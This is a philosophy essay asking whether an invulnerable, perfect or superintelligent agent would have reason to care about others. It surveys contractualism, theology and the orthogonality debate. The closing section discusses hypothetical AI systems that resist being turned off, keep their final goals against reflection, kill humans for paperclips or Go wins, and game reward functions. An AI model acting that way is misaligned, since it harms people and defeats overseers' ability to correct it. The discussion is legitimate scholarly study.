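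In 1955 the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used game theory to divide playing time between two musicians who disturb each other, Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a trumpeter. Luke prefers silence to both of them playing at once, and Matthew prefers the reverse. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite's analysis gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, objects that if Matthew were a drummer who did not care whether Luke was playing, the same analysis would let him play as often as he liked. Rawls concludes that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice, because people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling disputes by force and cunning.

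Rawls asks instead which principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics, politics and psychology, but not their own social class, talents, strength, aims in life or generation. Someone could still threaten to hold out for principles that favoured him, but he could not tell which ones those were. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls thinks they would choose two principles. The first guarantees equal basic rights and liberties, and the second allows social and economic inequalities only under certain conditions, including that they benefit the worst-off.

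An agent that foresaw everything would know exactly how each principle would affect it, which is what Rawls's veil of ignorance hides. It could still work out what it would choose without that knowledge, much as a judge who has seen inadmissible evidence can work out what verdict the rest of the evidence supports. Rawls says that anyone can take up the standpoint behind the veil at any time by reasoning within its limits. The agent could therefore still learn what justice requires, but it would also know exactly what it stood to gain by ignoring those requirements.

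Rawls finds one case in which bargaining power survives the veil of ignorance. The people behind it know that they are all alive at the same time, so they could agree to save nothing for later generations. They would lose nothing, since earlier generations have already saved or not, and later ones cannot retaliate. Rawls therefore adds assumptions, such as that people care about their descendants and must choose a savings principle they would want earlier generations to have followed. In this respect, each generation is like an invulnerable being in relation to its successors, and Rawls cannot make it treat them fairly through ignorance alone.

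Rawls also lets the people behind the veil know that they live in the circumstances of justice. Resources are moderately scarce, nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest, and people acting together can block anyone's plans. He takes this account largely from Hume, and he thinks that without such circumstances there would be no occasion for the virtue of justice. So although nobody behind the veil knows how strong they are, Rawls has already ruled out the agent that would have the most bargaining power. The veil itself gives him no reason to do so. If people thought that one of them might be able to dominate the others but did not know which one, they would have even more reason to want protection.

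### One owner for almost all the water

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagines the people of a county negotiating over water rights when one landowner already controls most of the water. He needs nobody's cooperation and hates having his position questioned. It might be irrational for his neighbours to insist on a minimum supply for everyone, since this could enrage him and leave almost all of them worse off. But Scanlon thinks insisting would not be *unreasonable*, and his version of contractualism is about what people could reasonably reject.

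Now imagine a much stronger landowner, an invulnerable immortal who owns every well but one in a dry valley where a thousand people live. The remaining well can keep only 600 of them alive. The owner never drinks and wants nothing that the villagers could give it. One principle, Keep, permits owners to do as they like with their wells. Another, Share, requires anyone with water to spare to let thirsty people drink. If the owner and the villagers had to bargain over which principle to adopt, the owner could insist on Keep, because it would lose nothing if the talks failed.

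To apply Rawls's test, we have to drop his assumption that nobody can dominate the rest. A person behind the veil might then turn out to be any of the thousand villagers or the owner. If each position were equally likely, she would have about a 40% chance of dying of thirst under Keep. Under Share, she would lose something only if she turned out to be the owner, and then only water she had no use for. Rawls does not let her assume that the chances are equal. He argues that someone with no idea of the probabilities should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. The worst outcome under Keep is dying of thirst, so maximin also favours Share.

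On Scanlon's view, an act is wrong if it could not be justified to others on grounds that they could not reasonably reject. The review *What we owe to each other by T. M. Scanlon* reports that Scanlon recognised this might seem empty, because utilitarians presumably also think they can justify their acts to everyone. His view becomes more definite when we compare people's objections one by one. A thirsty villager can object that Keep would let her die, whereas the owner can object only that Share would take water it will never drink. Her objection is stronger, so she can reasonably reject Keep and the owner cannot reasonably reject Share. The owner knows that it could ignore this result, but that ability does not give it an objection to Share.

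Parfit's version is the Kantian Contractualist Formula, which Philosophy Now's *On What Matters by Derek Parfit* quotes as "Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will". To apply it, we imagine each person in turn having the power to choose which principles everyone will accept. Nobody needs anyone else's agreement, so nobody can bargain. Rawls removes the advantage of the strong by imagining that they don't know how strong they are, while Parfit removes it by imagining everyone with the same complete power to choose. Parfit also assumes that everyone knows all the relevant facts, so an agent with full foreknowledge could apply his formula without pretending to know less than it does.

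A villager who would die under Keep could not rationally choose it. Parfit can show that the owner could rationally choose Share by assuming only that everyone has sufficient reason to give a stranger's well-being at least a millionth as much weight as their own. Share would save 400 lives in this valley alone, and the owner would lose almost nothing. All three tests therefore require the owner to let the villagers drink.

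Parfit can make such a modest assumption because the imagined choice affects everyone who would live under the principles. He compares the choice to a referendum on taking $10,000 from each of 100 million rich people and giving it to the world's poorest. A rich voter who cast the deciding vote would lose $10,000, but the poor would gain a hundred million times as much.

An immortal could lose more than this comparison allows for. Suppose a principle would give fifty more years of life to each of 100 million people, or five billion years in total. At a millionth of the usual weight, those years would count as much as 5,000 years of one's own life. A mortal could therefore rationally choose the principle even if she would die as a result. A vulnerable immortal that would lose a million years might not have sufficient reason to choose it. Parfit would then have to rely on his more controversial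 view that we always have sufficient reason to make the choice that is impartially best. This problem does not arise for the owner of the wells, because it cannot die and has no use for its water.

### The Triple Theory

Parfit argues that his formula leads to rule consequentialism, the view that we ought to follow the principles whose acceptance would make things go best. In outline, the argument is:

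1. We ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept.
2. Everyone could rationally choose the principles that would make things go best.
3. There are no significantly different principles that everyone could rationally choose.
4. So we ought to follow the principles that would make things go best.

The second premise has to be true even of people who would do badly under the best principles. Parfit imagines a woman, Blue, who would die young under these principles, as would the people she loves. He thinks she could still rationally choose these principles, because they would save millions of others. To support the third premise, he argues that any significantly worse principles would be much worse for certain people, who would have both personal and impartial reasons not to choose them.

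Which principles Scanlon's test supports depends on whether people can combine their objections. As Adams (2001) explains in *Scanlon's Contractualism*, Scanlon rejects consequentialist theories that add up benefits to different people, because he wants to take each affected person's interests fairly into account. Suppose doctors could give either one person twenty more years of life or a thousand other people five more years each. If we compare objections one by one, the first person has the strongest. Parfit thinks that Scanlon should let the others combine their objections, since together they would lose 5,000 years.

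Parfit's other proposed revision concerns people who do not exist yet. A wasteful energy policy might greatly lower the quality of life in later centuries without being worse for any particular person, because different people would have been born under a different policy. So nobody could object on their own behalf. Parfit thinks that in such cases Scanlon should let us reject a principle on the grounds that it would make things go much worse.

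Rawls's reasoning can lead to yet another conclusion. In an example of Parfit's, one policy would let Green live to 25 and a thousand other people live to 80. Another would let Green live to 26, but the others only to 30. Maximin favours the second policy, because Green is the worst-off person either way and lives longer under that policy. According to Parfit, Rawls accepted that this reasoning is too extreme for many questions about distribution and applied it only to the basic structure of society. Contractualists can therefore agree that the owner must share but disagree about who should benefit most.

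Parfit revises Kant's and Scanlon's formulas and combines them with rule consequentialism in what he calls the Triple Theory. On this theory, the principles that determine which acts are wrong are the ones that would make things go best, the only ones that everyone could rationally will, and ones that no one could reasonably reject. Parfit says that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists have been climbing the same mountain on different sides. Times Higher Education's *On What Matters, Volumes I and II* quotes his conclusion that what matters now includes "that we rich people give up some of our luxuries". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* treats the convergence of the three traditions as an answer to pessimism about moral progress.

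The philosopher Simon Kirchin doubts that unifying the three theories is worth what they have to give up. Parfit replies that sailors jettison cargo to save the passengers. Many Kantians had regretfully decided that the Formula of Universal Law could not be made to work, and Parfit thinks his revisions rescue it. But the more he has to revise the theories, the less their agreement shows that separate traditions discovered the same truth. He says we have strong reasons to accept the Triple Theory, but he does not claim that we ought to, and he allows that we could justifiably reject it if it conflicted too often with our intuitions.

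In *Parfit's 'Triple Theory'*, McNaughton and Rawling (2014) doubt that any of the three theories is on the right track. All three are constructivist, meaning that an act is wrong *because* a principle that has passed a certain test forbids it. But if the owner lets a child die of thirst, the child's death seems enough to make this wrong, whatever principles people could will. A contractualist might answer that the child's thirst is what makes Keep unacceptable, so the two explanations can both be right. But then the child's thirst provides most of the explanation, and an agent that ignored it would probably not be moved by a test based on it.

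### Why should the owner care?

Even if the owner agreed that keeping the water was wrong, it could still ask what reason it had to share. Rawls discusses a similar question about people in a just society whose aims are such that having a sense of justice is not good for them. He accepts that we cannot truthfully recommend justice to them as a virtue, if this means that they have rational grounds of their own for being just. Parfit takes Rawls to be admitting that people who would gain from injustice and do not care about morality may lack sufficient reason to do what justice requires, in which case reason would require them to act unjustly.

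Rawls thinks that society may still make such people comply. Everyone benefits when others are just, so people behind the veil would agree to penalties that keep just institutions stable. Those who cannot value justice will be less happy under these institutions than if they could, and Rawls says only that "their nature is their misfortune". But nobody could punish the owner of the wells, and it does not need anyone else to be just. The villagers would suffer from its indifference, while it would lose nothing.

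Parfit traces the admission to Rawls's desire-based theory of reasons. On this theory, if we know that people are rational, we know only that they will pursue their aims intelligently, not what those aims will be. If the owner would not care about the villagers even after informed deliberation, Rawls cannot say that it has a reason to care. The veil does not help, because it shows only what the owner would choose if it did not know who it was. Parfit concludes that contractualists need an objective theory of reasons, on which the villagers' thirst gives the owner a reason to care, whatever the owner wants.

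Even with such a theory, Parfit's formula does not guarantee that everyone has decisive reason to avoid wrongdoing. Blue can rationally choose a principle under which she would die young, because in the imagined choice this would save millions of people. In real life, obeying the principle might save only one stranger, and she might then have sufficient reason to disobey, even though disobeying would be wrong. The owner's real choice is much closer to the imagined one, since its decision about the wells settles what happens to everyone in the valley. The lives that give it sufficient reason to choose Share as a principle also give it a strong reason to let people drink today.

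Scanlon also rejects desire-based theories, but his account of moral motivation differs from Parfit's. According to *What We Owe to Each Other*, the special authority of right and wrong comes from the value of living with others on terms that we could justify to them, a relation Scanlon calls mutual recognition. He thinks friendship shows its value. If a friend would steal a stranger's kidney to save your life, you might find this unnerving as well as touching, because it suggests that your own kidneys are safe only as long as he likes you.

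An amoralist does not see why it should matter whether he can justify himself to others. Scanlon thinks this is worse than failing to see the point of chess or music, because it affects how the amoralist regards all of us. This explains why the villagers should mind the owner's indifference, but not yet why the owner should mind it, since the owner's own kidneys are not at risk and the owner may not want friends.

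The owner's lack of equals need not rule out mutual recognition. A surgeon can justify an operation to a patient who knows no medicine. The patient only has to be able to understand reasons and object to them. The villagers can do both, so the owner could have this relation with them, and Scanlon can say that it is worth having even if the owner would never miss it. But the relation may matter so much to people largely because they have to live with one another. If the owner denies that it has any value for a being that lives apart, Scanlon has no neutral way to prove the owner wrong.

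It would also be strange if the owner shared its water mainly to improve its relations with the villagers, since their thirst is a more direct reason to share. Scanlon could reply that nobody can sincerely want to justify herself to thirsty people without taking their thirst seriously. The owner would then need some moral concern before it could value the relation in the right way.

### Beings that cannot reason

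A deer that drinks in the valley cannot accept or reject a principle, so it is not obvious how contractualism could protect it. Scanlon considers the possibility of imagining trustees who object to principles on behalf of creatures that cannot speak for themselves. A trustee for the deer could object to a principle that let the owner fence off every spring, because the deer would suffer. Scanlon does not insist that we extend morality in this way, and he also considers the view that an animal's pain gives us a strong reason to relieve it even though we owe the animal no justification.

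In Parfit's formula, "everyone" means all rational beings, so the deer has no say in which principles they choose. But Parfit thinks we have reasons to relieve any conscious being's pain, so the deer's suffering can affect which principles rational beings have reason to choose.

A trustee might show that keeping the deer from water was wrong, but showing this would not give an indifferent owner a reason to care. Scanlon could not appeal to the value of mutual recognition here, because a deer cannot consider the owner's reasons or offer its own. Parfit could still say that the deer's thirst gives the owner a reason to let it drink.

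## Would a perfect being have to be good?

An invulnerable owner of wells might let people die of thirst out of cruelty, or because it did not see why their thirst mattered. But an all-powerful, eternal, all-knowing and perfectly rational being could not overlook anything that mattered. Philosophers of religion call such a being God, though we can ask how it would behave without believing that it exists. If even this being, the most powerful agent possible, could ignore everyone else without being irrational, then reason does not require every agent to have moral concern for others.

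According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfect Goodness*, philosophers usually understand a perfect being's perfect goodness as excellence in its desires, character and actions, and usually take this excellence to be moral. But calling the being perfectly good does not show that power, knowledge and rationality would make it good.

### Swinburne's argument

The British philosopher Richard Swinburne (2022), in *God's Moral Goodness*, argues that a perfect being would have to be good. A being with unlimited knowledge would know which of its possible acts were good or bad, and which were better than others. Swinburne thinks that anyone who believes an act is good has some motive to do it, and a stronger motive if they believe it is better than the alternatives. In his view, someone who felt no such motive would not have the concept of moral goodness. Human beings often fail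 to do what they think best because they have inclinations they did not choose, such as laziness or greed. An omnipotent being would have no unchosen inclinations, so nothing would stop it from doing what it knew to be best.

Sometimes there is no best act. If stars are good and more stars are better, then however many stars the being creates, it could have created more. Swinburne therefore says that it does the best act if there is one, one of the best if several are equally good, and otherwise some good act, but never a bad one. It may still allow bad things to happen, much as a surgeon without anaesthetics may cause great pain by amputating a limb to save a life. But an omnipotent being could save the life without the pain. It could allow suffering only if it had the right to do so and if some good at least as great were logically impossible without the suffering.

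On this argument, power and knowledge together guarantee goodness. Gyges' ring gave him the power to satisfy desires he already had, whereas Swinburne's being has no desires that could compete with its judgement. Like Kant's holy will, it never experiences morality as a constraint.

A follower of Hume would say that a being with no unchosen inclinations would do nothing. It might know that saving a child was better than letting her drown, but this belief would not move it unless it already cared about children or about doing good. Swinburne has to hold that moral knowledge can motivate an agent by itself. Anyone who believes in amoralists also denies this.

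### A perfect being that need not care

The American philosopher Mark Murphy has a different objection. In his reply to Swinburne, *God is Not Best-Acting* (2022), he says he thinks there are no truths about what it would be morally best for a perfect being to do. He grants that if there were, the being would know them and act on them.

In *God's Own Ethics* (2017), Murphy bases his view on the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between two kinds of reason. It is irrational not to act on a *requiring* reason unless something counts against doing so. A *justifying* reason makes an act rational, but an agent needs no reason to ignore it. A cook whose pan has caught fire has a requiring reason to put the fire out. A fine evening might give her a justifying reason to go for a walk, but she wouldn't need a reason to stay at home.

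Murphy thinks that the good of creatures gives a perfect being only justifying reasons. Such a being can rationally create people and help them, but it can also rationally do neither. This goes further than Parfit's claim that you could rationally save your leg instead of a stranger's life. Saving your leg would be your reason for letting the stranger die, whereas Murphy's perfect being could rationally let the stranger die without having any reason to.

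Murphy, a moral rationalist, thinks that a perfect being with no decisive reason to help others has no duty to help them, and so does nothing wrong by not helping. So there is no gap between rationality and morality for such a being, but only because morality does not require it to care about anyone.

### Why the usual reasons might not apply

Murphy thinks that if one agent has reason to promote another's good, something must explain why, and that the standard explanations don't work for a perfect being. Hobbesians appeal to our need for one another, but a perfect being needs nobody. Humeans appeal to sympathies that are not part of reason, but Murphy denies that a perfect being would have them. Aristotelians appeal to what makes someone a good member of their species, but a perfect being does not belong to ours. The Kantian argument Murphy finds most plausible is Nagel's, which relies on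 each agent recognizing that they are merely one person among others, and Murphy denies that this is true of God.

That leaves the objectivist view that creatures are valuable in themselves and that their value gives every rational agent a reason to promote their good. Murphy regards this view as controversial in any case, and he finds it especially hard to believe that the goodness of creatures could compel a being that is the source of all goodness other than its own.

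This is a weak reply to Parfit, since agony feels the same to the person suffering it, whoever created them. Creating someone does not obviously make their pain less important.

Murphy also argues that a perfect being would be fully sovereign, and that it is more sovereign the more discretion it has over what to create and whom to help. Duncan (2018), in his review of *God's Own Ethics*, doubts this. He imagines finding a button that would wipe out malaria with no bad effects, and refusing to press it because he does not want to think about malaria for even a moment. His refusal would suggest that he was blind to a strong reason. Duncan accepts that a perfect being might have a good reason not to end malaria, but he does not accept that a perfect being could leave malaria alone simply because it didn't want to bother.

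Duncan also objects to one limit Murphy places on the being's discretion, which is that it never intends evil, either as an end or as a means. Murphy explains that someone who intends an evil makes it part of what would count as success. He thinks this would be an unfitting way for a perfect being to respond to its own goodness. But Duncan finds it implausible that a perfect being could be indifferent to suffering and yet never intend it.

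### Intending evil and making use of it

The rule against intending evil does not protect creatures from much. Murphy distinguishes between intending something bad and using it. Suppose he drinks another cup of coffee, knowing it will keep him awake, and plans to use the sleepless hours for administrative work. He uses his sleeplessness but does not drink the coffee in order to lie awake. Similarly, he thinks, God could use the early deaths in natural selection to bring about human beings without intending those deaths.

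Swinburne (2023), in *Response to Papers Critiquing "God's Moral Goodness"*, accepts this distinction but thinks it applies only when there is no harmless way to achieve the same end. If a man treads on someone's toes on his way to the coffee when he could have gone another way, Swinburne says he intended to do it. Since God could have created human beings without natural selection, God would have intended the deaths.

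Swinburne's test seems too strict. A motorcyclist who rides past a hospital at night when he could have taken another road may wake the patients without intending to, since his plan would not have failed if they had all slept through the noise. But he still shows a serious disregard for them. The case supports Murphy's account of intention, but it also shows how much harm an agent can do without intending any.

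Wilson's *Murphy's Anselmian theism and the problem of evil* describes an extreme example from the philosopher Erik Wielenberg. A perfect being wants to produce a beautiful visual display followed by a symphony. To do this, it creates a few people whose lives are short and excruciatingly painful, although it does not intend their pain. Murphy suggests that a perfect being would create only for the sake of some creature, which might rule this out. But as Murphy anticipated, we could add a second group of people who enjoy the music. Murphy ultimately accepts that a perfect being might be able to create such a world if it had a good reason, though he denies that the sufferers would owe it allegiance.

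### Do God and human beings share the same basic reasons?

Murphy argues that very different agents should have very different reasons. Swinburne replies that the differences might all come from applying the same principles to different circumstances. In an example from Murphy's book, he has a reason to teach students at Georgetown University that you do not have, because he has agreed to teach them. But you both have reason to keep your agreements. Swinburne thinks God and human beings likewise share the most general moral principles, which apply differently because God has more power and knowledge and a different causal role.

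In his first paper, Swinburne argued that these differences would increase God's obligations. If a patient's survival depends almost entirely on one physician, that physician has a greater obligation to avoid mistakes than one whose mistakes would probably do no harm. Parents are only a small part of the cause of their child's existence, whereas God would be the full cause. So God would have a far greater obligation than parents to make sure people's lives were good.

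This would follow if God's relation to human beings were like a parent's to a child, but Murphy denies that the comparison holds. Murphy suggests that moral goodness may be like speed, which is an excellence only in beings with certain limits. Only something that occupies a limited space can move quickly from one place to another, so a being that was everywhere would not be less perfect for lacking speed.

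Swinburne also argues that promoting the well-being of creatures is part of what "morally good" means. If so, Murphy's perfect being would not be morally good in the ordinary sense, but Murphy already accepts this. The meaning of the phrase cannot show that the being has reason to be morally good.

Swinburne's last defence is that almost everyone, religious or not, finds it implausible that a perfect being would let its creatures suffer for no good reason. Murphy thinks we should put little trust in our reactions to an agent so far outside ordinary life. His caution is sensible, but it also applies to his own judgement that a being with more discretion over its creatures would be greater.

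### Would a perfectly rational being prefer a better world?

Jordan, in *The Divine Ethic and the Argument from Evil*, tries to reach Swinburne's conclusion without assuming that a perfect being has any moral duties. He describes a deer trapped by a high fence as a forest fire approaches. Jones sees the deer on a surveillance camera and could open a gate by flipping a switch, without harm or inconvenience to anyone. Jordan stipulates that she has no duty to help deer. She does nothing, for no reason. Jordan thinks she lacks mercy, and that a perfect being who did the same would also be less than perfectly rational. He argues that a world without pointless suffering is better than an otherwise similar world with it, and that a perfectly rational being would not knowingly choose the worse of two worlds when it could just as easily have the better one.

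Jordan's principle is hard to apply if there is no best world. He discusses a man in hell to whom the devil offers a single gamble for a place in heaven, with odds that improve every day. If the man always waits for better odds, he never gets out. Likewise, a being that could always create a better world would never create anything if it refused to settle for less than the best. But Jordan could rely on the weaker principle that a rational being removes pointless suffering when everything else would stay the same.

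Murphy, in *Divine Rationality, Divine Morality, and Divine Love*, would reject even this. He thinks suffering is bad for those who suffer, but that an agent has reason to prevent it only if the agent has reason to care about them. He thinks all human beings should care about one another's suffering, but that a perfect being could fail to care without making any mistake, so it need not rank a world with pointless suffering lower than one without it. Murphy and Jordan therefore disagree about whether one world can be better than another in a way that every rational agent must recognise. Perfect consistency would not settle this, because a consistent agent could rank the two worlds either way.

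Wilson has a more damaging objection, because it uses Murphy's own assumptions. Murphy believes that a perfect being is perfectly free, meaning that only its assessment of the reasons influences its choices. Suppose it sees that helping someone would be good in some way, and that nothing counts against doing so. It would then have a motive to help and no motive not to, and it could not refuse out of laziness or on a whim. So Wilson argues that the being would help even if reason permitted it not to.

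Murphy might answer that the being could choose arbitrarily, just as a hungry donkey can reasonably pick either of two equally good bales of hay. But Wilson points out that the donkey wants both bales, whereas a being unmoved by reasons would not want to do anything. If the good of creatures only made helping them permissible, and did not count in favour of it, the being would have no motive to create them.

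Wilson suggests that Murphy could solve the problem by supposing that the being has some preferences that do not come from reasons. It might then prefer music to people and neglect them without being irrational. But Murphy would have to give up the claim that the being is perfectly free. If it is perfectly free, it will act much as Swinburne expects, unless it has other reasons, perhaps aesthetic ones, that outweigh the good of creatures.

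### Does omnipotence include the power to do evil?

A being that could never choose evil might seem less powerful than one that could. Morriston (2001), in *Omnipotence and necessary moral perfection*, argues that no being can be both omnipotent and necessarily good. A necessarily good being could not possibly do something that nothing could justify, such as torturing every innocent creature forever. But an omnipotent being must have the power to do it, and a being has the power to do something only if it could possibly do it.

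One reply is that a good being has the power to do evil but could never bring itself to use it. A man who cannot commit rape because he is paralysed is different from one who cannot bring himself to do it. Morriston agrees that they differ, but he thinks omnipotence requires the power to choose as well as the power to act on one's choices. We would not call a being omnipotent if it could make anything it chose but could never choose to make anything purple. Morriston also imagines a being that can choose only what is evil or necessary for some evil. It could easily torture children but could never make a baby smile unless this led to something worse. If this limitation means it is not omnipotent, he argues, then a being that can choose only good is not omnipotent either.

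Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, held that to do wrong is to fall short in action, so the ability to do wrong is a weakness. Morriston thinks this is hard to accept for anyone who believes people freely and knowingly choose evil. Mawson (2002), in *Omnipotence and necessary moral perfection are compatible*, tries to accept both views. He describes a man who drowns his wife so that he can live with his lover on the insurance money. The man knows this is wrong, and his desires do not overwhelm him. He calmly decides that his future happiness is a stronger reason than the wrongness of murder.

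Mawson concludes that people do wrong through ignorance, through weakness of will, or because they want something reasonable that they cannot get by acceptable means and judge that it outweighs the moral reasons against getting it. An omnipotent being would never be in the last position, because it could get whatever it had good reason to want without doing evil. To do evil, it would therefore have to act against the balance of reasons, and Mawson does not think that being unable to do this is a lack of power. He ends by saying that although power may corrupt, "absolute power perfects". Morriston (2003) replies in *Are omnipotence and necessary moral perfection compatible?* that Mawson has neither shown that omnipotence rules out wrongdoing nor allowed for a genuine power to choose evil.

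Mawson's argument explains why an omnipotent being would not need to murder anyone for money. It does not apply to an omnipotent Caligula who wants people to suffer for its own sake, because no innocent means could achieve that aim. To rule out such a being, Mawson has to say there is no good reason to want people to suffer for its own sake, or at least that there are always better reasons not to cause such suffering. That claim is plausible, but it follows from a view about reasons, not from omnipotence.

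### Powerful agents that are not perfect

Mawson's point would still partly apply to an agent that was imperfect but far stronger and better informed than any human being. An agent that could make its own food would not need to steal any, and the more ways an agent has of getting what it wants, the less often it needs a harmful one. But a powerful agent might still want more than it could get harmlessly, or want something harmful in itself.

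Swinburne's argument needs an agent with great power over its own desires as well as over the world. Zeus can throw thunderbolts, but he cannot stop himself from being jealous. Even an agent that could rewrite its desires might use the ones it already had to decide which to keep, and knowing every ordinary fact might not tell it which ones it had reason to keep. Wilson's argument is even harder to apply, because it works only for an agent whose preferences all come from reasons.

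Some of Murphy's doubts also apply to any agent that needs nobody, lacks sympathy and belongs to another species, since these features would undermine the Hobbesian, Humean and Aristotelian arguments for helping us. But a very strong agent that was not God would still be one person among others, so Murphy offers no reply to Nagel that it could use. It would also not be the source of all goodness and could not claim a perfect being's sovereignty, so Murphy's positive case for discretion would not excuse it for ignoring malaria.

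If such an agent created other conscious beings, it would be harder for it to reject Swinburne's comparison with parents. It would have caused those beings to exist and would be largely responsible for how their lives went, and it could not claim that its perfection made it too different from a parent for the comparison to apply.

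## Would a superintelligent AI come to care about others by reasoning?

An artificial intelligence (AI) could one day be far stronger and better informed than any human without being perfect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every area of interest. If wrongdoers always make some mistake in reasoning, a superintelligence might find the mistake and come to care about others without being taught to. Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt this.

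### Intelligence and final goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, where an agent's position on one need not affect its position on the other. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns all matter, including people, into paperclips.

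Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a version of the thesis, using "intelligence" to mean only the ability to achieve goals in varied situations. He thinks "efficiency" would be a better word. A cruise missile explodes even when it will kill people, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave any differently.

Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted above all to be less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long, and one that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly pursue it. He excludes such goals and argues that highly intelligent agents could have almost any others. In one classic design, an agent has a function that scores possible outcomes, and it plans in the same way whatever the scores are, so a designer could replace one set of scores with another. Armstrong also points out that anyone who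 thinks a particular goal is impossible for an intelligent agent must believe that a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive to build an efficient machine with that goal would fail.

The orthogonality thesis does not by itself conflict with moral rationalism. A paperclip maximizer could be very good at choosing means to its goal and still fail to respond to the strongest reasons it has. Parfit could accept the thesis and still call such a machine substantively irrational. Armstrong deliberately avoids the words "reason" and "morality", and he reports that Bostrom did not base the thesis on Hume's theory of motivation.

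This conflicts, however, with arguments that derive concern for others from the ability to pursue goals. If Smith is right that an ideal agent must want to help others, a machine that cared only about paperclips could never be ideal in his sense, no matter how efficient it became.

### Could the paperclip maximizer think better of it?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that people who fear a superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, meaning abilities that match or exceed ours in every relevant area. But the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving whatever goals one has. Ethics is one of the relevant areas, so a machine with general intelligence could reason about ethics better than we can and reconsider its own goals.

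Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a machine that wants to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI readily suppose that the machine might realise that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They do not suppose that it might also realise that killing all humans is bad. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow for the first three realisations but not the fourth.

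*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) replies that being able to consider a thought is different from being led to accept it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would help it reject the idea. If "bad" means "bad for winning at Go", a Go-playing machine would be right to say that killing everyone is not bad in itself. If "bad" means "reducing the balance of pleasure over suffering", the machine could agree that killing everyone is bad and carry on anyway, because it cares only about Go.

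Häggström also explains why a machine that reflected on its final goal would usually keep it. Suppose the paperclip maximizer considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. While it deliberates, it can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching would nearly always lead to fewer, so it keeps its goal. It would switch if doing so led to more paperclips. For example, a stronger machine might threaten to smash the maximizer and every paperclip it came across unless the maximizer adopted the new goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did.

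This argument resembles Williams's claim that deliberation has to start from some motive. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine could not come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular. It assumes that an agent can have a final goal that stays fixed however well the agent reasons, which his opponents deny.

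### Three conditions for moral truth to move a machine

Häggström thinks moral truth would change the maximizer's behaviour only if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them would compel such an agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but does not rule it out.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of philosophers who specialise in the nature of moral claims. About 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something necessarily has a motive or reason to do it. If these opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share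 is probably lower. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other motives can override the moral one. A superintelligent AI might not be psychologically normal, or another goal, such as making paperclips, might outweigh its moral motive.

Dung argues that even the strongest form of internalism would not protect anyone. Suppose a machine says that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. A strong internalist can accept that this is possible and say that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, as she would say of an amoralist who writes excellent papers on ethics. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so it does not predict what a capable machine will do.

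An internalist could answer that such a machine would fail Häggström's second condition, because it would not really have learned that killing is wrong. But the machine could still kill people, even if it knew everything about what death does to them and could predict perfectly which moral claims the best human judges would accept. To rule this out, the internalist would have to show that a machine could not become so capable without also making real moral judgements.

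Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea of treating an agent's changes of mind as a path through all the goals it could have. The orthogonality thesis suggests that such paths could end at almost any goal, while Häggström's three conditions suggest that they all end at the same one, which is to follow a single moral truth. Perhaps there are instead a few possible final goals, and the one a machine reaches depends on the goal it starts with.

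Even a machine that satisfied all three conditions might be dangerous. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that morality requires us to produce as much pleasure as we can. Human brains are far from the most efficient arrangement of matter for producing pleasure. In that case, a perfectly moral machine might give our interests their full weight and still kill us and replace us with something that enjoyed itself more.

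### Do moral and other abilities develop together?

The philosopher Peter Railton makes the more modest claim that a highly capable machine might normally, though not necessarily, acquire moral sensitivity. Dung reports that Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support. Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally depend on each other. For example, a robot that cares for patients might have to learn what a groan means while learning how to lift someone. If both abilities have the same source, engineers could not easily remove one without damaging the other.

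Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, not moral understanding. A torturer, for example, needs to recognise pain as much as a nurse does. This is a good answer if Railton means only that capable machines will notice what matters morally. If he means that noticing and caring develop together, Dung needs some reason to think that a machine could notice what matters morally without caring about it.

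He finds one in reinforcement learning, a common method of training AI systems. Engineers choose a reward function, which scores the system's results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score. Systems can become very good at maximising scores that have little point. Some systems learning to play video games found ways to collect points without playing as the designers intended, such as moving in circles indefinitely. But Dung leaves open whether a machine could learn the full range of real-world skills under just any reward function. If only some reward functions would work, a superintelligence's abilities would limit what goals it could have.

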